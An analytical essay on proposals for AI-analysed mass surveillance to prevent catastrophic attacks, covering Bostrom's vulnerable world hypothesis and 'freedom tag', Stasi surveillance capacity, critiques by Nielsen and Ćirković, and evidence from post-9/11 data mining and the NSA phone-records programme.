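# AI-analysed mass surveillance as a defence against catastrophic attacks

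## What is proposed and what AI changes

AI-analysed mass surveillance is a proposed defence against mass killing by individuals and small groups. States would observe nearly everyone, software would interpret what the cameras and microphones pick up, and police would step in when somebody began to prepare an attack. The proposal combines population monitoring, which is the continuous observation of all or nearly all people rather than named suspects, with preventive policing, which is detecting and stopping a crime while somebody is still preparing it. Secret police forces have attempted something similar using officers and informants, and the newer suggestion is that machines could do most of the watching.

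The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2019.

### The freedom tag

In Bostrom's vignette, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He presents it as slightly more advanced than devices already in use, such as the ankle tags that several countries offer as an alternative to prison, police body cameras, the trackers some parents put on their children, and mobile phones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI algorithms classify the wearer's activities in real time based on hand movements, nearby objects and other situational cues.

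When the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens, listens through headphones and decides what to do. The mildest step is to ask the wearer over an audio link for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. In the small fraction of cases where wearers carry on after repeated warnings, they may be arrested or otherwise penalised. Wearers may remove the tag only where other sensors can adequately monitor them, which in the story includes most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.

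To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces, name tags and other identifying data until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human overseers monitor the freedom officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom called the system the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could see any inmate.

Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used. He adds in another note that the details are only illustrative. Glasses could replace the necklace, or the software could send an anonymised feed to a hundred random citizens, whose votes would decide whether the authorities saw it. He also mentions a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear tags. That would be closer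 to ordinary surveillance of suspects, though the list would be much longer.

Bostrom argues that one particular danger gives states a reason to acquire the capacity for the kind of monitoring shown in the vignette, but he expressly declines to say whether that reason outweighs the reasons against.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The danger is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

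Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent would be more than a billion deaths. Bostrom estimates that, as a share of the people alive at the time, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold well below human extinction because he wanted to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thought that something less than extinction would be enough to do so.

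The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
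3. Diverse motivations. People and states act from a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these last few the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The number is a guess. The group matters because the threat of punishment does not deter its members, and police who arrive after an attack are too late to stop it.

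Population monitoring most directly addresses what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual would make civilisational devastation extremely likely. A weapon can qualify by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy.

His main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In the counterfactual, anyone could release the energy of the atom by passing an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining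 would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, expelled students and professors would have started guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. No state could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation.

In Bostrom's scenario, hundreds of people acting separately would together devastate civilisation by each destroying a city. Their motives include hatred, extortion, delusion and curiosity. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors abandon cities, give up electricity and glass, and severely punish anyone who possesses the forbidden materials, perhaps by executing them on the spot. They enforce these rules with paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring.

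### What watching used to cost

Informants and raids are the traditional means of watching a population, and East Germany used them about as extensively as any state has. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by the late 1980s, according to BStU, the agency that formerly kept the Stasi's records. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the population as 16 million, which works out to one employee or informant for every 57 people. *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), a set of teaching notes from Germany's Federal Archives (Bundesarchiv), gives a more recent estimate of about 180,000 informants, which changes the ratio to one in 59.

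Both ratios overstate the Stasi's capacity to watch people. Full-time staff ranged from kitchen help to the minister, as Jens Gieseke notes in his volume of the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. Estimates cited by the Bundesarchiv suggest that about a third of them did no secret-police or intelligence work, and some 10,000 worked on espionage abroad. Informants are even harder to count. Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, attributes 173,000 of the 189,000 to the domestic units. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk has disputed the total, partly because it included people registered as keepers of safe houses. Archive researchers examined his objection in the BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). In 245 of the 502 usable safe-house files they sampled, they found no civilian whom the Stasi had recruited for the purpose. They suspected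 that selective destruction of files had skewed the sample, and they advised against removing whole categories from the total. But they stressed that the total is a count of files, many of which lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods. An active informant typically met his handler only every few weeks.

Following one person through 16 waking hours a day takes 112 hours a week, or 2.8 jobs of 40 hours. To follow all 16 million East Germans this way, the state would have needed about 45 million watchers, nearly three times its population. Even if all 280,000 staff and informants, including cooks and guards, had watched people full time, they could have kept only about 100,000 people under constant observation, roughly one East German in 160.

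Anyone might appear in a Stasi report, but the Stasi could not have watched everyone all the time. So when BStU writes that this workforce made total surveillance of East German society possible, "total" must mean something weaker than continuous observation. Stasi-Mediathek is more careful, saying that the Stasi assigned informants to particular places and people, and that there were so many of these that the coverage tended towards blanket surveillance.

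### Collecting, interpreting, acting

Mass surveillance involves collecting data, interpreting it and acting on the result. The Stasi needed labour for all three, and notes from the Bundesarchiv give some idea of how much.

Collecting information could itself be laborious. To bug a room, Stasi specialists had to enter it unnoticed or disguised as tradesmen, and they needed a listening post within 30 to 300 metres. This is largely why the Stasi bugged rooms only about a sixth as often as it tapped telephones.

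Interpretation was the next bottleneck. When the Stasi tapped a line, evaluators recorded the calls and typed out what the speakers said. In 1986 the Stasi listened in on almost 2.6 million calls and produced about 170,000 reports from them, or about one for every fifteen calls. Mail had the same bottleneck. An inspector who looked only at the outside of envelopes could get through 4,000 to 6,000 items in a shift, and the Stasi checked about 90,000 a day. Checking the contents took longer, because staff had to open and copy the suspicious letters and evaluators then searched the copies for suspect passages. BStU's *About the archives* puts the surviving documents at 111 kilometres of shelving, including informants' reports and summaries of tapped conversations. Some 12 kilometres of this is file cards from about 5,700 indexes. For most of the ministry's history, these were the closest thing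 its officers had to a search function.

Acting on the information also took a lot of work. One of the Stasi's methods was *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), a covert campaign in which officers spread rumours, arranged failures at work and provoked quarrels to try to paralyse an opponent or break up a group. It usually took a great deal of staff time, its success was uncertain, and the Stasi used it comparatively rarely.

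Since then, technology has made the three jobs easier to different degrees. In his December 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which is learning where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, from spying, which is learning what they say to each other. Surveillance once meant following somebody around. Now phones routinely record locations and credit cards record purchases, and companies keep the data because storage is cheap. Spying remained rare even after microphones were everywhere, because somebody still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

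Schneier expects AI to replace that labour. A generative AI system can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. He concedes that such systems miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that people do too, and that an operator can make millions of copies of software. Once conversations have been saved, an official could ask who has discussed a given subject in the past month, or who is plotting a crime. The official could also ask, in Schneier's example, who is planning to attend a political protest.

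The freedom tag uses AI at the same stage. Cameras and microphones collect the data, which requires no intelligence. AI then does almost all of the sorting, the task for which East Germany would have needed the 45 million watchers. A human officer reviews the flagged feed, and an inspector or a police unit goes to the door. AI could take over parts of this last stage too, and a drone may arrive before any person does, but questioning and arresting people is still slow physical work.

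Bostrom's system would need much more from AI than Schneier describes. Most of Schneier's examples involve searching stored records after the fact, when an investigator already knows what to look for. To prevent an attack, software would have to recognise preparations as they happen, from video and audio as well as text, and early enough for an officer to intervene. Whether present systems can do this, and at what cost, is a separate question.

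A system that sorts people into suspicious and unsuspicious can miss attackers or flag innocent people, and three quantities describe how it performs. The base rate is the share of the screened population who are attackers. Sensitivity is the share of attackers whom the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags over a stated period. The period matters because a tag that classifies its wearer's behaviour all day has many more chances to err in a year than in an hour.

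## The case for being able to watch everyone

Bostrom arrives at mass monitoring by ruling out the alternatives. He hypothesises that devastation results from continued invention combined with weak policing, weak global governance and varied human motives, so avoiding it means changing at least one of these. He concludes that only far better preventive policing offers general protection against weapons individuals could easily use, including ones nobody has foreseen.

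### Ruling out the alternatives

Stopping all invention would be the most direct remedy, but Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic. He defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so a complete halt would require ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

He is more hopeful about selective restraint. Under what he calls differential technological development, researchers and funders would slow down dangerous work and speed up protective work. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation, for instance, because making uranium easier to enrich would weaken a barrier to nuclear proliferation and make nuclear energy only slightly cheaper. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to develop the defence before the weapon.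 But if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances, selective restraint only delays the danger.

Bostrom considers changing people's motives even less promising, at least against Type-1 vulnerabilities. If a weapon lets one person devastate civilisation, reducing the number of willing attackers achieves little unless it reaches zero. He estimates that halving their number would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

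The estimate reflects how little anyone knows about the power of a weapon that does not yet exist. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude. If some technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about equally likely that the person could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would take 1,200 attackers with the weakest of these weapons, 120, 12 and two with the next three, and one with the strongest. If every member of the residual attacks and succeeds, a residual of either 8,000 or 4,000 could cause devastation with any of the five weapons, so halving it from 8,000 would not reduce the risk in this example.

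Bostrom does not show how he gets from this assumption to 5 or 10 per cent, but a continuous version of it gives a similar answer. Suppose that N people are willing and able to attack, and that the number needed for devastation lies somewhere between one and some figure above N, with equal probability for each tenfold range. The chance that N attackers are enough is then proportional to log N, and halving N lowers that chance by the fraction log 2 / log N. The reduction is 10 per cent for about a thousand attackers, 7.7 per cent for 8,000 and 5 per cent for about a million.

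Secrecy might delay an attack, but scientists elsewhere can make the same discovery, and the more people who could publish a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will. Bostrom notes that governments have mostly classified military and intelligence secrets, and have seldom tried to stop dangerous science from spreading. US law does treat information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the start, whoever produces it. Defence agencies can also order patent applicants to keep an invention secret, though this doesn't affect inventors who never apply. Scientists have rarely censored themselves. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on fission, but a later debate about withholding avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom concedes that successful suppression might leave no public trace, so it may have worked more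 often than the record shows.

Restricting materials works well when they are scarce, but not when they are everywhere, like the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" scenario. Even the certainty of being caught does not deter people who will accept any punishment. Extra caution by one laboratory does almost nothing to stop other people from developing and using a weapon.

The remaining option is to stop attackers while they prepare. The police would have to see what people were doing and reach them in time, but they would not have to keep the discovery secret, change anybody's mind or remove every battery from circulation. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making the fullest use of existing technology could deal with "a considerable chunk" of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities, and he expects better surveillance technology to extend the protection.

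### Building the system before anyone needs it

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to wait until a particular danger appears. Bostrom replies that there may not be time. A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, not counting the time needed to win political support, and there might be only hours or days of warning. In his example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and a popular blogger seeking page views explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction.

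Bostrom suggests that states could develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance and real-time interception in advance, without at first using it anywhere near fully. He admits that even a system on standby would make oppression more likely, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes Julian Sanchez's 2013 warning that such an architecture would be difficult to dismantle and too potent in the wrong hands. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm conditions might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a crisis, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Even if it increased that risk, he thinks the protection might be worth it.

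Keeping the system on standby would solve less of the timing problem than it seems to. The cameras, network and response units would have to be in place already, and people would have to put on their tags within hours. Software could recognise preparations for an unforeseen weapon only after somebody had told it what to look for. In the blogger's case, officials could use the published instructions to do this at once, but attackers would be reading them at the same time.

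Governments would also have to build the system before a catastrophe, when Bostrom expects public support for it to be weakest. He expects strong support for drastic measures after a few great cities are destroyed, but thinks the will to act may never form without such evidence. One way round this, he thinks, is gradual growth in surveillance. People may accept more and more monitoring for convenience, or to prevent things that outrage them, such as child abuse, until universal surveillance is only a small step away. This could put the cameras and microphones in place, but it would not by itself produce a trained response force or the safeguards that are supposed to make the system tolerable.

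Milder measures would burden the public less. Bostrom suggests tagging "individuals of heightened concern" instead of locking up people whom unreliable indicators mark as possible attackers. More mildly still, the authorities could bar people under only weak suspicion from obtaining the equipment and materials needed for an attack. Both measures depend on identifying dangerous people beforehand, so they would miss an attacker whom nobody suspected. The case for watching everyone rests on the possibility of such attackers.

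His citizen-review variant keeps everyone under observation but limits what officials see. They would receive the identifiable feed only if at least ten of the hundred reviewers thought it deserved investigation. This would be a real check on the authorities, but the vote would leave police less time to intervene.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason, meaning one that can be outweighed, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, which he leaves open. He says little about the difficulties of building such a system and almost nothing about the possible harms. He warns readers not to infer from this that the arguments against it are weak.

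This argument supports being able to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. It supports other monitoring only if that monitoring helps to create this ability.

People have often taken Bostrom to be making a stronger claim. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reported that he had made a case for mass government surveillance in a TED talk in Vancouver, and had suggested in conversation there that everyone be fitted with freedom tags. Bostrom told the newspaper that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that two structural features of the world order leave it vulnerable, and that a general remedy would require both extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of solving the worst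 global coordination problems. Cherwell also quoted him as conceding "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

This matches the paper, though its summary makes the stronger reading understandable. The summary says that civilisation "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with such inventions, and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. Bostrom is claiming that a certain kind of safety would require this surveillance, not that the safety would justify it.

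### Whether the remaining option would work

Even if every alternative fails, monitoring might fail too, leaving no general protection. Bostrom himself says that monitoring's feasibility depends on how long it takes to use the weapon, how observable the preparations are, and whether police can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to ban.

"Easy nukes", the example where the other remedies most clearly fail, also scores badly on all of these. Because the ingredients are household objects and the method is simple, an attacker's preparations might be short and look innocent until the last moment. A camera might detect a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, but the police might have only minutes to get there.

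The arithmetic behind the 5 or 10 per cent estimate creates a further problem, because in that calculation arresting half of all would-be attackers reduces the risk of devastation by exactly as much as persuading half of them not to attack. The table below applies the continuous version of Bostrom's assumption to a residual of 8,000 people, all of whom would otherwise attack successfully.

| Attackers stopped | Attackers left | Risk of devastation, compared with stopping none |
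|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 92% |
| 90% | 800 | 74% |
| 99% | 80 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 23% |

On these assumptions, a police force that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers would only halve the risk. It would still save a great many cities, which the table doesn't show because it counts only harm above the threshold for devastation. But Bostrom recognises that the general protection he has in mind would require near-perfect prevention, and he asks for "extremely high reliability". He gives no evidence that any surveillance system could achieve it. The freedom tag illustrates what intensive monitoring might look like, and falling prices for cameras and computing bear on whether a state could afford it, but neither shows how many attackers would get through.

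The strength of the pro tanto reason therefore depends on the chance that the system would work as well as on the chance that the world is vulnerable. Someone who thought the hypothesis very likely true, but near-perfect interception very unlikely, would have only a weak reason to build the system.

### How many people would attack

Bostrom cites no source for his guess that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one person in a million. He reasons that any randomly selected person has some small chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, so a large enough population will almost certainly contain some who do. That reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how small the chance is. If it were one in a billion, the residual would be eight people rather than 8,000.

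Bostrom gives little historical evidence of how many people would be willing to carry out a catastrophic attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. This is good evidence that such groups exist, but two organisations are too few to establish a rate per million people. He also points to malicious hackers, some of whom have acted from ideology or curiosity, or have crippled city services to extort money. He accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons than to hack maliciously.

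Not everyone with a motive on Bostrom's list is necessarily undeterrable, either. Threats and bargaining might work on an extortionist, who wants to be paid and presumably wants to live to spend the money, but they would not work on a sect that wanted the world to end. Of the people who might destroy a city under some circumstances, therefore, only some could be stopped by nothing but physical interception, and Bostrom's argument for ruling out deterrence depends on the size of that smaller group.

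Still, his argument can hold even if the figure is far off. If the true residual were 800 rather than 8,000, the risk in the table would fall by only about a quarter, and even with a residual of eight attackers, nearly a quarter of the original risk would remain. His argument depends more on the assumption that extremely powerful weapons are about as likely as moderately powerful ones. Bostrom says only that we should "arguably" assume something of this kind. If weapons that let a handful of people devastate civilisation are much less likely than weapons that would require thousands of attackers, the size of the residual becomes important again, and so does any policy that reduces it.

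### Whether the world is vulnerable

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) takes the danger seriously but doubts the remedy. Nielsen, who works at the Astera Institute, asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap ways to cause immense destruction that are nearly impossible to govern. He warns against dismissing them because they seem absurd. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Energy is also not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Nielsen calculates that if electricity could be converted efficiently into a nuclear explosion, a kilotonne would cost around $50,000.

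He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, because carbon dioxide normally suppresses it. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so anybody who learned the chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the science. If the science holds up, the example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it, though it doesn't show that ours is vulnerable.

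Nielsen argues that easy means of destruction could exist even though none has been found by accident. Chance explores only a minute fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, he points out, whereas people who understand the physics can search deliberately. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even under present institutions we are extremely unlikely to invent something that makes ruin nearly inevitable. He regards the two as ends of a continuum, and does not think ordinary empirical tests can settle where we are on it, because the question concerns all possible future technologies.

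Whether a dangerous technology makes mass surveillance necessary also depends on what else a society has invented. Nielsen notes that fire is easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, fire services and suitable laws. Similarly, cheap vaccines or good protective equipment might make an engineered pathogen survivable without surveillance. Bostrom partly anticipates this, because he holds that a vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection. The prospect of better defences therefore doesn't refute his claim about what a Type-1 vulnerability would require, but it does affect how often one is likely to arise and how long it would last.

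A defence has to be deployed as well as invented. A vaccine may have to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. But if defenders could catch up within a few years, the argument would support monitoring only for those years. This is a more limited proposal than permanent surveillance, provided that governments would switch the system off.

### Mapping dangerous inventions and shrinking the residual

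Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that this makes technological development look too random. He argues that researchers could map possible technologies and their connections, and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares this to repairing a car with tens of thousands of parts, which seems hopeless to the owner but not to a good mechanic, who knows roughly what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. Ćirković presents the proposal as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation, and concedes that it could count as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom already recommends.

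Bostrom allows in his paper that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, which is why he thinks differential development can help at all. He also notes that risk assessment can increase the danger by producing information that attackers could use. A reliable map of the most destructive inventions would help them. Nielsen worries similarly about naming dangers, and suggests that early warnings about AI inspired several of the people who started the leading AI companies. A map could still be worth having if only a few people saw it, but it would then depend on secrecy, which Bostrom considers a stopgap.

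Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If the effect is real, a surveillance state could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. Ćirković draws on scholarship about the morbid side of totalitarian ideologies, but his main example is fictional, and he does not estimate how many people such regimes radicalise. By Bostrom's arithmetic, halving a residual of 8,000 would lower the risk by only 7.7 per cent, and doubling it would raise the risk by the same amount. Ćirković's objection would be decisive only if repression multiplied the number of attackers many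 times over, or if the risk were more sensitive to their number than Bostrom assumes.

### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen finds it far from clear that the benefits of Bostrom's system would outweigh its harms. He suspects there are other ways out, but does not name them because he has not decided which is the most promising. He does not reject all surveillance, and asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. By "provably" he means very strong assurances, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

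He is optimistic partly because he thinks some obvious improvements are still untried. Governments and companies have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight, and have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German.

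But as Nielsen acknowledges, Apple does not have the power of life and death over him. A system for intercepting attackers would need the power to send armed police to somebody's door, often before that person had harmed anyone. Apple's restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a state with that power would behave. Nielsen has not yet offered a design that would constrain such a state.

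## The case that mass monitoring does not find rare attackers

Bostrom's argument requires a system that can identify attackers whom nobody suspected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies looked for ways to do this with phone, travel and purchase records, and several critics argued that it would not work. The critics were writing about data mining, which means searching large databases for patterns and using those patterns to predict what people will do. Most of their objections apply to any attempt to find a handful of attackers by examining everyone, although they did not have anything like the freedom tag in mind.

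### Too few attacks to learn from

Jonas and Harper (2006) set out the objection at length in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at Cato. They distinguish subject-based analysis, which starts from a known person or thing and traces links to others, from pattern-based analysis, which starts with no particular person and searches a large dataset for statistical signs of what people are about to do.

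They illustrate the subject-based kind with a man who, according to an informant, visited Afghanistan in June 2001 and took scuba training some years later. If investigators also learn that al-Qaeda plans to have divers mine cruise ships, the facts together may justify looking into him.

Pattern-based analysis needs examples to learn from. Companies build fraud models from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas Jonas and Harper counted only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned and carried out differently. They concluded that these were too few cases for any model to learn what preparation for an attack looks like. They also objected to flagging people whose calls, travel or purchases are unusual, because everybody is unusual in some respect. Terrorists could also evade such a search by behaving as normally as possible, which might make it worse than searching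 at random.

Schneier (2006) reached the same conclusion in *Data Mining for Terrorists* by asking when data mining works. He thought it needed a well-defined profile, a reasonable number of attacks a year and false alarms with minor consequences. Credit card fraud meets all three conditions. Thieves used about 1 per cent of American cards each year, many of them bought luxury goods or things that were easy to resell, and a false alarm only required a phone call from the bank. Terrorist plots meet none of these conditions, and Schneier calculated that even an implausibly accurate system would produce a billion false alarms for each real plot.

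The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) was more open to the idea. It treated the success of data mining in business as a reason to explore its use against terrorism, but considered that problem vastly more difficult. One difficulty was the lack of ground truth, meaning known right answers against which to check predictions. A bank can ask a customer whether a purchase was genuine and use the answer to improve its model, but terrorists are so rare that an agency seldom gets such an answer. The report concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

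Jonas and Harper also describe an attempt to find terrorists by searching records, which they take from a book by the journalist Robert O'Harrow. In the days after 11 September, Hank Asher, who owned the information service Seisint, searched its records for people in America whose characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. His first search returned 32,000 names. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure, because more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong.

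That is a harsh way to score Asher's search. About one in 16 million people in the US was a hijacker, compared with one in 240 on his list, a rate some 66,000 times higher. The FBI could have looked into all 1,200 people on the list. The better objection, which Jonas and Harper also make, is that Asher ran his search after the attackers and their methods were known. Even then he missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and criteria based on ethnicity and religion would not have found an attacker from a different background.

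### What a false lead costs

Jonas and Harper argue that false leads take investigators away from real ones. The National Research Council expected a search for anomalies to produce more than any reasonable number of investigators could check. Schneier cites a *New York Times* report that computers in the National Security Agency (NSA) eavesdropping programme were producing thousands of tips a month. He says FBI agents had to chase these tips, and every one was a false alarm.

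Bostrom's design reduces this burden somewhat. His freedom officer can begin by asking the wearer for an explanation over the audio link, which is more like a bank's phone call than an FBI investigation. But the bank's call works because it reaches the cardholder, who has every reason to tell the truth, rather than the thief. An attacker wearing a tag would be answering for himself and could have an innocent explanation ready. The officer would then have to send somebody to look or let him carry on.

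### Starting from known suspects

Jonas and Harper argue that investigators should start from people they already have reason to suspect. Their main evidence is the failure to do this before 11 September. In January 2000, covert surveillance revealed that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA learned in March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the FBI or the State Department. The investigation into the bombing of the USS Cole brought al-Mihdhar to the CIA's attention again in January 2001, but he still entered the United States on a new visa that July.

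The FBI began searching for the two men in late August. It treated the search for al-Mihdhar as routine and gave it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Yet al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book. The hijackers had shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards, so finding these two could have led to others. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that detaining them might have derailed the plot. Jonas and Harper admit that this is easy to say in hindsight.

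Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, credits old-fashioned investigation with catching the London "liquid bombers" in 2006.

These cases do not establish how often attackers are already known to the authorities. Jonas and Harper give no rate for attackers in general. They identify two suspects among 19 hijackers, about 11 per cent, but all 19 belonged to one plot. A reliable figure would have to cover every attack in a given country and period, including foiled ones, and record what the authorities knew about each attacker beforehand. It would also have to count the people who never attacked anybody but about whom the authorities knew just as much. If police had files on 20,000 people and one of them became a killer, his being "known to the authorities" would not mean that police could have picked him out.

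Following leads also requires a known suspect to start from. Al-Qaeda's operatives met, travelled and lived together. A person who reads the instructions for a catastrophic weapon and tells nobody may have no connection to any suspect, and Bostrom thinks universal monitoring might be necessary to stop this kind of attacker. The critics offer good advice about organised groups but little help against a lone attacker, though they argue that searching everyone's records would not find him either.

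### The phone-records programme

The critics had little evidence about how government programmes performed. When Senator Patrick Leahy asked about this after a hearing, Harper (2007) answered that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. Taipale (2007) disagreed with the Cato paper in his own Senate testimony. He argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that good design could reconcile them with privacy.

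Much better evidence became available after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the US executive branch, drew on classified files and briefings for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Section 215 is the part of the Patriot Act under which a special court had approved the programme since 2006.

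Under the court's order, the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The records showed the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said. The agency kept them for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a starting number, or "seed", and one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve all the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. This could reveal that two suspects had a mutual contact, even if neither one's calls to that person looked odd.

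The intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programmes had contributed, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Board examined all 12 and sorted them by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once.

| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
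| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Supplying numbers quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Revealing that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one previously unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The Board accepted that intelligence can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. But most of the information the programme provided duplicated the FBI's own work, and the Board saw little sign that requesting particular suspects' records would have failed to produce the rest.

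One of the 12 cases was a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, then put his home under 24-hour surveillance and followed him to New York. Zazi had been unknown, and was found because he wrote to somebody who was already being monitored. The phone records only corroborated information about an accomplice whom investigators already knew about and who was arrested months after the plot failed. More than 100 agents from the Denver office alone were soon working on the case, which shows how much work a single serious lead can involve.

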